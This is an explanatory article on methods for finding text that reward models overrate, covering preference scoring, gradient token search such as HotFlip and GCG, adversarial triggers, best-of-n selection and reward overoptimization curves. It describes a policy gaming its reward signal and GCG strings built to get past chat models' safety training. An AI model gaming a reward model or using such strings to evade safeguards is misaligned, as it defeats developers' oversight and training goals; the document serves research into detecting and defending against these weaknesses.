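# Search methods for finding text that reward models overrate

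## What reward models score and what counts as an exploit

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers of chat assistants want to train on human preference, but people cannot read every response that a training run produces. So the developers collect human comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to them, and train the assistant using the reward model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

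Reward models are an imperfect substitute for human judgment. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found well-regarded reward models that gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Such texts are a problem because any process that selects or trains on high scores can drift towards them. Researchers therefore search for them deliberately, using methods that differ considerably in what they need and what they can find. Comparing those methods requires understanding what a score means, which is less than it seems to mean.

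### Training on pairs

The usual training example is a prompt with two responses, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. Annotators can also rank more than two responses at once. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Each such ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer. It reads the prompt and response as tokens (words or parts of words), and the extra layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number.

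To learn from pairs, the developer needs a rule that connects two scores to a choice. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write s(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(x, A) − s(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

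loss = −log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)).

Suppose response A scores 5 and response B scores 3. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that people prefer A about 88% of the time. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 4 means about 98%. The loss is about 0.13 if the annotator chose A and about 2.13 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

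The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 105 and 103 give the same 88%, as do −1 and −3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states as a proposition that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the fitted score converges to the true reward only up to an additive constant, so more data does not determine that constant. A score of 5 on its own therefore does not show whether a response is good or bad.

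The rule also assumes that people's preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, and that it doesn't matter which annotator made the comparison (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Real preferences often violate these assumptions. If one annotator likes short answers and another likes long ones, the network still has to return one number for each answer. Even so, the simple recipe remains competitive. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss, and their best model outscored every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

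### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution over responses has moved from that of its starting model. The penalty limits how far training can change the policy to raise the score. A simpler use of reward models is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. Developers also filter training data by keeping the top-scoring fraction of a large collection.

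Best-of-n sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so the free constant does no harm there. Filtering pools responses to many prompts, so the constant can determine which prompts remain. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and, for each of six reward models, kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. The kept responses had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from every score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

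The prompt-level part of the score therefore carried information about quality, even in the three tested models trained on pairs, which lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. But the pairwise loss does not constrain this part of the score, so training on pairs does not guarantee that it will be informative. The safe way to look for overrated texts is to compare a suspect response with other responses to the same prompt.

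### Scores for steps, and language models as judges

A single score for a long mathematical solution reveals little about where it went wrong, so a process reward model scores each step instead. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of step labels: human annotators who check every step, automatic procedures, and mixtures of the two. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic procedure in which a second model writes several continuations from the end of a step, and the label is the share that reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 do, the step receives 0.75. This method is inexpensive, but a faulty step can still get a high label if the second model is good at recovering from mistakes.

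Step scores trained on such labels lie between 0 and 1 and can be read as probabilities, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, but they must still be combined into one score for the whole solution. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) combines them according to each model's training objective. It uses the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which is trained to estimate the chance of eventual success, and the minimum over all steps for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which is trained to locate the first error. With step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95, the last-step rule gives 0.95 and the minimum rule gives 0.2. An attacker can raise the last step's score by adding text at the end of a solution, but this cannot raise a minimum set by an earlier step.

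A language model can also score responses without training on preference pairs. The developer writes instructions on how to judge, supplies the prompt and the response, and asks for a verdict or a rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten sampled ratings for each response to get usable scores from two commercial judges. Some process reward models similarly write a critique of a step, then use the probability of the word "yes" over "no" as the step's score. Any search method that needs only a score can attack such a judge just as it would attack an ordinary reward model.

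### The two conditions for an exploit

The proxy reward is the score from the reward model under attack, and the gold judgement is whatever a study uses to measure real quality. An exploit is a response with a high proxy reward and a low gold judgement. Both conditions need checking, because good answers are supposed to get high proxy rewards too. If one of sixteen sampled responses scores far above the others, it may be the best answer, or it may be nonsense with a phrase that happens to raise the score. Pushing the score higher wouldn't show which it is.

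Bukharin and colleagues write the two conditions as a pair of inequalities. An attack succeeds if it produces responses A and B to the same prompt such that the reward model scores A above B but the gold judgement puts A below B. Because both responses share a prompt, the free constant cancels. This rule is weak because any ordinary misranking satisfies it, even a near tie between two similar texts. They therefore add a stricter version for experiments with simulated preferences: the reward model must score A above the starting model's average response, and A's gold score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below that model's average. They describe this as the bottom 5%, but in a normal distribution only 2.5% lies that far below the mean. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as exploits, is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. One word-substitution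 attack in their comparison succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the loose rule and on none under the strict one.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use a simple test that needs no new judgements. They edit a response that annotators rejected and count a success when the reward model scores it above the response that annotators chose. The test relies on the original label to establish that the edited text is worse, so it assumes that the edits did not improve the text. That assumption is safe for random character swaps but less so for edits that substitute plausible words.

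The same two conditions apply to general tendencies as well as single responses. A bias hypothesis is a sentence naming a feature that a reward model may overrate, such as needless elaboration. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from 50 scored response pairs, filtered candidate hypotheses with counterfactual tests, and found six potential mechanisms of this kind, including polished or prestigious language and quantified uncertainty. They remain potential because showing that a feature raises the score establishes only the first condition, and some polished answers are in fact better.

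### What can serve as the gold judgement, and how it errs

Human readers are the natural choice for judging whether a text is overrated, since the reward model is supposed to predict their judgments. But they are expensive, and Bukharin and colleagues point out that they can easily miss small failures. Reading alone is often not enough to judge well. The annotation protocol of Liu and colleagues requires annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code before judging it. Without such help, an annotator may be misled by the same confident tone that raised the reward model's score.

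A second reward model is cheaper and can score every response that a search produces. In a simulated setting, the researcher treats this second model as the gold model, relabels the training pairs with it and trains the target on those labels, so any disagreement is by definition the target's mistake. Outside simulation, the two models may share faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that all of them scored a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge in front. Two such models would agree on an overconfident falsehood, and the exploit would go unnoticed. A gap between two models may also reflect a fault in the gold model, since the oldest of the five favoured long correct answers while several newer ones penalized length.

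Language-model judges bring more general knowledge to the task, and Bukharin and colleagues used two of them alongside human readers. But these judges can also be misled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a standard judging prompt with instructions to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, which would be unnecessary if these things didn't affect judges. Tamber and colleagues also cite earlier work in which inserted text fooled language models judging the relevance of passages. If a search finds text that fools language models in general, a language-model judge can't reliably identify it as an exploit.

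If a mathematics problem has a known answer, solutions can be checked against it mechanically, and their phrasing doesn't affect the result. Tiwari and colleagues use this check to measure accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. However, a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still passes, so the check misses the kind of error that process reward models are meant to catch. Most requests to chat assistants also have no answer key, so they can't be checked this way.

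### Four choices that define a search

Anyone designing a search for exploits has to choose which texts it may produce. Some searches replace tokens freely and end with strings that no person would write. Others produce only text that a language model would plausibly generate. A freer search can find texts with higher scores, but those texts may never appear in ordinary training, where the policy starts out writing fluent text.

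A search can have white-box or score-only access to the reward model. White-box access means having the model's weights, and therefore its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the score and so help identify promising edits. Score-only access means being able only to submit text and read its score, so the search has to learn what works from those scores.

The simplest objective for a search to maximize is the proxy reward alone, with the gold judgement applied afterwards to the results, but much of the text it finds may then be good. Alternatively, the objective can include a penalty for text that a second judge also rates highly. Bukharin and colleagues reward their attacker for the target model's score minus a multiple of a second reward model's score, provided that the first score exceeds a threshold set separately for each prompt. This directs the search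 towards text on which the two models disagree, but it also makes the results depend on any errors in the second model's scores.

The last choice is the budget, the number of scores the search may request. Tamber and colleagues score 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 scores for a single text. They chose a large budget because smaller ones made reward models look misleadingly robust. A failed search is weak evidence of safety unless its budget is known. Budgets are also hard to compare, because an attacker that needs only a few attempts per prompt may have used many scores during training.

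The four families of search differ on these choices. Gradient-guided token search can write almost any string, needs white-box access, usually maximizes the proxy reward, and uses many scores on each text. Best-of-n sampling can return only what its language model already writes. It needs score-only access, maximizes the proxy reward, and uses n scores per prompt. An attacker policy is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target overrates. It also needs only scores, can move well away from its starting model, and uses most of its scores in training. Evolutionary search keeps the best of a population of candidates and has a language model vary them. It also needs only scores. Its candidates may be responses or, as in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), bias hypotheses, each of which takes many scored responses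 to test.

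## Gradient search over tokens, 2017 to 2023

A search with white-box access can use the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to each number in the input. An image search can follow the gradient by slightly brightening or darkening each pixel, whichever raises the score, and the result is still an image. Text cannot be changed in such small steps. A language model first converts each token to a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and the gradient with respect to those numbers is well defined. But the vocabulary is finite, so a small step away from one token's embedding almost never lands on another's. The score may be higher at the new point, but no text corresponds to it.

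Between 2017 and 2023, researchers found several ways around this problem. They worked mostly on classifiers (networks that sort texts into categories) and language models, and others later applied their algorithms to reward models.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that read news articles one character at a time and assigned each article to one of four topics. They used the gradient to estimate what would happen if one symbol jumped straight to another. Write e_old for the embedding of the token now in some position, e_new for the embedding of a possible replacement, and g for the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding in that position. Then

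estimated gain = (e_new − e_old) · g,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the score as if it changed at a constant rate all the way from one token to the other.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the current token's embedding is (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.2, 0.9). A candidate with embedding (0, 1) differs from the current token by (−1, 1), so its estimated gain is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7. A candidate with embedding (2, 0) differs by (1, 0), so its estimated gain is 0.2 and it ranks below the first.

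The estimates take much less computation than exact gains, which would require a separate forward pass through the network for every symbol at every position. One forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute the gradient are enough for all positions, and each estimate then takes only a dot product. To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each one and used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial edits at each step.

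The search kept ten partial edits at a time and could change up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence. Human judgement was the reference standard, and readers' median accuracy at the same task fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% after the edits.

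Swapping whole words is harder to defend as an attack, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the verdict. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to be close in meaning to the original words and the same part of speech, they could create only 41 adversarial reviews with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

### From estimate to shortlist

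HotFlip's beam search ranked edits by their estimated gains. These estimates can be wrong because a swap moves the embedding a long way, and the true score does not change at a constant rate over that distance. In the example above, suppose that the true score of an embedding (u, v) is 0.2u + 0.9v − 0.8v². Its gradient at (1, 0) is still (0.2, 0.9), so the estimates are the same as before. The current token scores 0.2, the candidate at (0, 1) scores 0.1, and the candidate at (2, 0) scores 0.4. The swap with a predicted gain of 0.7 therefore lowers the score by 0.1, while the swap with a predicted gain of 0.2 raises it by 0.2. A forward pass on each changed text would reveal this error, which cannot be detected from the gradient alone.

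Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for universal triggers, short token sequences that cause a chosen prediction when added to any input. Their search starts from a filler such as "the the the", averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, and uses a linear estimate based on that gradient to list the top candidate tokens for each position. It then runs the model on those candidates and keeps the ones that work best. Checking more candidates this way greatly improved the results. They also tried taking a small step in embedding space and rounding to the nearest token, but that converged more slowly.

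"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" (2019) reports that putting the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search excluded sentiment words, since adding a word like "amazing" to the front of a negative review would be a trivial way to change the classifier's prediction.

Other triggers were ordinary words, and these revealed more about the models. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the true entailments as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. Wallace and colleagues then tried other words strongly associated with contradiction, without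 using the gradient, and the model's accuracy on entailments fell to 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv". The search had exposed a bias in the dataset that anyone could exploit by counting words. A developer who searches for text that a reward model overrates would hope to find similar biases in the model and its preference data.

The same technique can find useful text. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for extra tokens that would help a language model classify film reviews without further training. At each step they used the linear estimate to list the k best replacements for one token, ran the model k times, and kept the replacement that made the correct labels most probable. With these prompts the language model RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy on the test set, against 85.2% with a prompt they wrote by hand. The best prompt placed "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone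 totally" after the review. The text was unreadable even though nobody was trying to deceive the model, because the objective rewarded correct labels and not grammar. The search also took a lot of computing for its time, with two days on eight graphics processors needed to try the various settings.

### Optimizing a distribution over tokens

Another approach optimizes a table of probabilities instead of a single text. The table has an entry for each token in the vocabulary at each position, and the model receives the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings at each position. For example, if a position has 50% on a token with embedding (1, 0) and 50% on a token with embedding (0, 1), the model receives (0.5, 0.5) there. Because probabilities can change by small amounts, the search can use ordinary gradient descent.

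The difficulty is that the search may settle on a blend that scores well even though none of the tokens in it does. The Gumbel-softmax distribution, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) introduced, reduces this problem. If θ_j is the adjustable weight of token j, G_j is a fresh random number from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature, then token j receives the share

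p_j = exp((θ_j + G_j) / T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + G_v) / T),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. At a temperature near 0, almost all the weight falls on one randomly chosen token, so the model sees something close to real text. At a high temperature the weight spreads evenly.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) applied this to classifiers. Because the whole calculation was differentiable, Guo and colleagues could add penalties for text that was improbable under a language model and for text that strayed from the original meaning. On the same news dataset that Ebrahimi and colleagues had used, the attack cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%. The optimization still ended with probabilities, so Guo and colleagues had to sample texts from these and run the classifier on each. Because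 the loss was computed on blends of tokens, a low loss did not guarantee that every sample would fool the classifier, so they kept sampling until one did or they reached a limit.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The method that became standard returned to single swaps. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to get past the safety training of chat models, but nothing in the algorithm depends on that purpose. For any differentiable score, it works as follows:

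1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current text to get the gradient at every position that the search may change.
2. At each of those positions, list the k tokens whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the gradient.
3. Build B candidate texts. Each copies the current text, picks one position at random, and replaces the token there with a random choice from that position's list.
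4. Run a forward pass on all B candidates, keep the one with the highest actual score, and return to the first step.

The second step leaves out e_old. This doesn't change the ranking of candidates within a position, because subtracting e_old · g would shift all their estimates by the same amount. The omission would matter for comparing candidates at different positions, but GCG chooses positions at random.

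With k = 256 and 20 changeable tokens, the shortlists contain 5,120 possible swaps, compared with about a million for a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of how language models respond to gibberish, used these values and scored 256 candidates at each of 1,000 steps. That is 256,000 exact scores for one text, about twice the maximum that Tamber and colleagues allowed in their attacks on reward models.

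GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in spreading its candidates over all positions instead of choosing one position in advance. This change had a surprisingly large effect when Zou and colleagues tested whether each optimizer could make the open model Vicuna produce a specified string exactly. GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt on 25, with the same number of candidates per step. The method of Guo and colleagues and another gradient-based optimizer, PEZ, succeeded on none. AutoPrompt probably did worse than GCG because some positions have no helpful swap at a given step, and choosing one of them wastes the whole step.

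The original algorithm replaces the current text with the best candidate, even if that candidate scores lower. This may help the search escape a text that no single swap improves. A variant in *The Safety Operator* (2026) accepts a candidate only when it improves the exact loss.

GCG can also search for one string that works on many prompts, by adding up the gradients and scores across them. Zou and colleagues start with a single prompt and add another each time the string succeeds on all the prompts so far.

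### Applying the search to a reward model

To attack a chat model with GCG, a researcher must first choose a target sentence, and the loss is the negative log probability that the model writes it. The sentence stands in for the behaviour the researcher wants, so a poor choice can lead to a string that produces the sentence but not the behaviour. A reward model needs no target sentence because it returns a single differentiable number, the proxy reward, which the search can maximize directly. Preference training leaves an additive constant in the reward undetermined, but this doesn't affect the search because the gradient of a constant is zero.

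*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) made this adaptation to find the responses that a reward model scores highest and lowest for a given prompt. Its version of GCG minimizes the squared difference between the reward and a target value, which maximizes the reward as long as the target is above every score the search reaches. Many of the highest-scoring texts were ungrammatical. Meaningless strings of programming-related tokens scored low whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst of something. The search supplemented an exhaustive scoring of single tokens, which is not feasible for longer sequences. Limited computing power restricted the search, so the best texts it found may not be the true maxima.

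Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran GCG at a larger scale on networks that closely resemble reward models. They replaced the output layer of language models with a classification head and trained the resulting classifiers on six tasks, two of them built from human comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. The attack appended ten tokens to each input and optimized them separately for each example. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Some tasks were constructed so that the added tokens could not change the right answer, and for the others they checked a random sample by hand to confirm that it had not changed.

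The success rate rose smoothly with computing power, so here too a search with little computing power would have made the models look more robust than they were. Model size had a less consistent effect. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. A developer can't assume that a larger reward model will resist the search better.

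Researchers have also used GCG with objectives that need no target sentence. *The Safety Operator* uses a loss computed from a model's internal layers, and *ADAPT* (2026) describes using GCG for feature visualization, the search for inputs that strongly activate a particular feature inside a network.

### The expense of each step, and attempts to reduce it

GCG depends on the assumption, stated in *ADAPT*, that the gradient entry for a token predicts how swapping in that token will change the loss. This is only roughly true, so the search must also calculate the exact loss for many swaps, which takes up most of its computation.

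One way to speed up the search is to choose better positions for token swaps. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, found that the best candidates usually replaced tokens whose own gradient entries were positive, meaning that the current token was raising the loss. They restricted the search to those positions and allowed several swaps at once, which made it up to 1.5 times faster. By dropping e_old, GCG discards the outgoing token's gradient entry, which HotFlip's estimate included, and the restriction restores some of that information.

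Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, try to avoid the backward pass by fitting a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the network's internal state during the forward pass. For attacks that change embeddings directly, this produced successful attacks at a 532% higher rate, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded. The gain for token swaps should be much smaller, because each GCG step makes one backward pass and then hundreds of forward passes, which would still be needed with a predicted gradient. Zou and colleagues describe those forward passes as by far the dominant computation. The regression also needs refitting for each new model and objective.

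Language models now design token optimizers. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent reads the existing methods and the log of its earlier attempts, writes a new optimizer, tests it, and repeats. Some tests involve forcing a model to produce random target tokens, which measures the optimizer's strength apart from any particular use. Each agent could run 100 experiments on the random targets. One run with GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens and took about 19 minutes per experiment. These agents still minimize a loss that involves a target string, so an optimizer that does better on that problem may or may not be better at maximizing a reward.

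### Unreadable text and uncertain transfer

Faster optimizers do not make the resulting text more natural. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple heuristics can easily detect ungrammatical triggers like "zoning tapping fiennes", and it aims to generate natural ones instead. However, if a whole response is gibberish and a reward model scores it above a sensible answer, testers do not need a careful annotator to give it a low gold judgement. The judgement is harder when the search only appends tokens to a real answer, because the result may still be useful to a reader.

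The strings that GCG finds may never come up in ordinary training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* makes the related point that a preference for ungrammatical text probably distinguishes the reward model from the assistant that developers eventually train with it. GCG also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't show that a reward model overrates long answers. It changes one token at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding an overrated tone, which takes many coordinated changes.

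The search also needs the model's weights, so an outsider can run it only on open models and then try the resulting text on others. This transfer has had mixed success. One trigger from Wallace and colleagues made a reading comprehension model give a chosen answer to 48.3% of "who" questions, but it worked on only 4.2% to 21.9% for three models not used in the search. Optimizing against two copies of the original model with different random seeds lowered success on the original to 34.4% and raised it on the other three to between 7.3% and 33.5%. Deleting tokens from a trigger sometimes made it more effective on another model, which suggests that those tokens were fitted to peculiarities of the first.

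Zou and colleagues optimized strings on open models and reported that they had success rates of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. They suspected that shared data explained part of the difference, since Vicuna, one of their open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Li and colleagues later found that strings optimized with GCG on Vicuna rarely worked on newer commercial models. Reward models trained on the same preference data might share more weaknesses than these chat models did, but results on chat models don't show whether they do.

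## Best-of-n sampling and ordinary policy training as searches, 2020 to 2024

Gradient search can produce almost any string, but developers mostly need to know about overrated text that a language model would write. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the two ordinary uses of a reward model, find such text even when no one is looking for it.

### Selection as a search

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used best-of-n sampling to compare scoring methods. They trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, sampled summaries from a language model, and measured how much people liked the top-scoring summary out of n, for n up to 2,048. They repeated the test with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The summaries ROUGE ranked first stopped improving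 at a smaller n, and at a much lower quality, than those the reward models ranked first.

Best-of-n has been described as a simple but inefficient way to optimize. It uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the result unchanged. One later method applies the same selection to bias hypotheses rather than responses.

Choosing a high score partly means choosing a large error. Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a response with a given score then has

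expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality and error both have mean 0 and variance 1, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. The reward model overrates it, but it is still better than the average response, so it isn't an exploit.

Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so a larger n never reduces it. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example by growing as the text becomes more unusual. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

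### How far best-of-n moves from its sampler

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the model that supplies the samples has a simple formula. For any response, let u be the share of the sampler's output that scores lower. A single sample is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, whereas the best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density under best-of-n, which comes to

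KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Going from 64 samples to 1,000 takes almost 16 times as much computation but adds only 2.7 nats. The density never exceeds n, so best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, but the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

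The formula assumes in effect that the n samples are all different. Beirami and colleagues show that it is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. For n = 1,000, every response must have a probability far below one in a million. Paragraph-length answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers usually don't, so for questions with one-word answers the formula overstates how far best-of-n moves from the original model.

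### Measuring the point where quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with KL penalties of different strengths. People compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This pattern, in which the proxy reward keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall, is called overoptimization.

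Tracing this curve in detail with human comparisons was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the gold judgement. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy while recording the gold score.

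Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's gold score to 0. The curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

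Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples. It falls to 0.95 by n = 1,000 and to 0.66 by n = 60,000. A search that stopped at 147 samples would show no decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. This success is much stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

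*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) still fitted the curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Such experiments generally use a gold model much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used the same synthetic setup, this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

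### What changed the curve

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues found that α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every size, and only β changed. In both cases, β fell as the reward model grew, and larger models led to better gold scores overall.

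More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

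Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n to reach the same result. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of an unpenalized policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have searched. The methods' gold scores were more alike at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at equal average reward, human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further from its starting model.

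A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but it didn't change the gold score at that divergence. Its effect on the gold score was therefore the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

One of their examples shows details that these averages leave out. They asked a 1.2-billion-parameter policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and ranked the answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, a clear exploit with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and it was still the best of 1,000. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave "A sponge", presumably in error.

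### What KL-penalized training converges to

The curves describe policies partway through training. For training with a KL penalty, mathematics also gives the end point. If β is now the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the β in the fitted curves), training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. As Beirami and colleagues state, the policy that achieves the maximum is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

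where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If response A scores 2 points more than response B and β is 0.5, the odds of A over B increase by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Unlike best-of-n, this formula places no fixed limit on how much more likely a response can become.

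### An exploit that appears once in a million responses

Suppose a worthless response to a prompt has the highest score, and the sampler produces it with probability one in a million. Best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, or about 0.1% for n = 1,000. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 693,000 samples. A developer who tests the reward model on this prompt with best-of-1,000 will almost certainly miss this error.

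How often a trained policy writes the exploit depends on how far the exploit outscores other responses. If all other responses have the same score, the optimal policy writes the exploit half the time when exp(gap/β) is about a million, where the gap is the exploit's lead in score. The gap must therefore be about 13.8 times β, or 1.4 points when β = 0.1. This policy has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats. Best-of-693,000 has a KL divergence of about 12.4 nats, and it also shifts its remaining responses towards very high scores.

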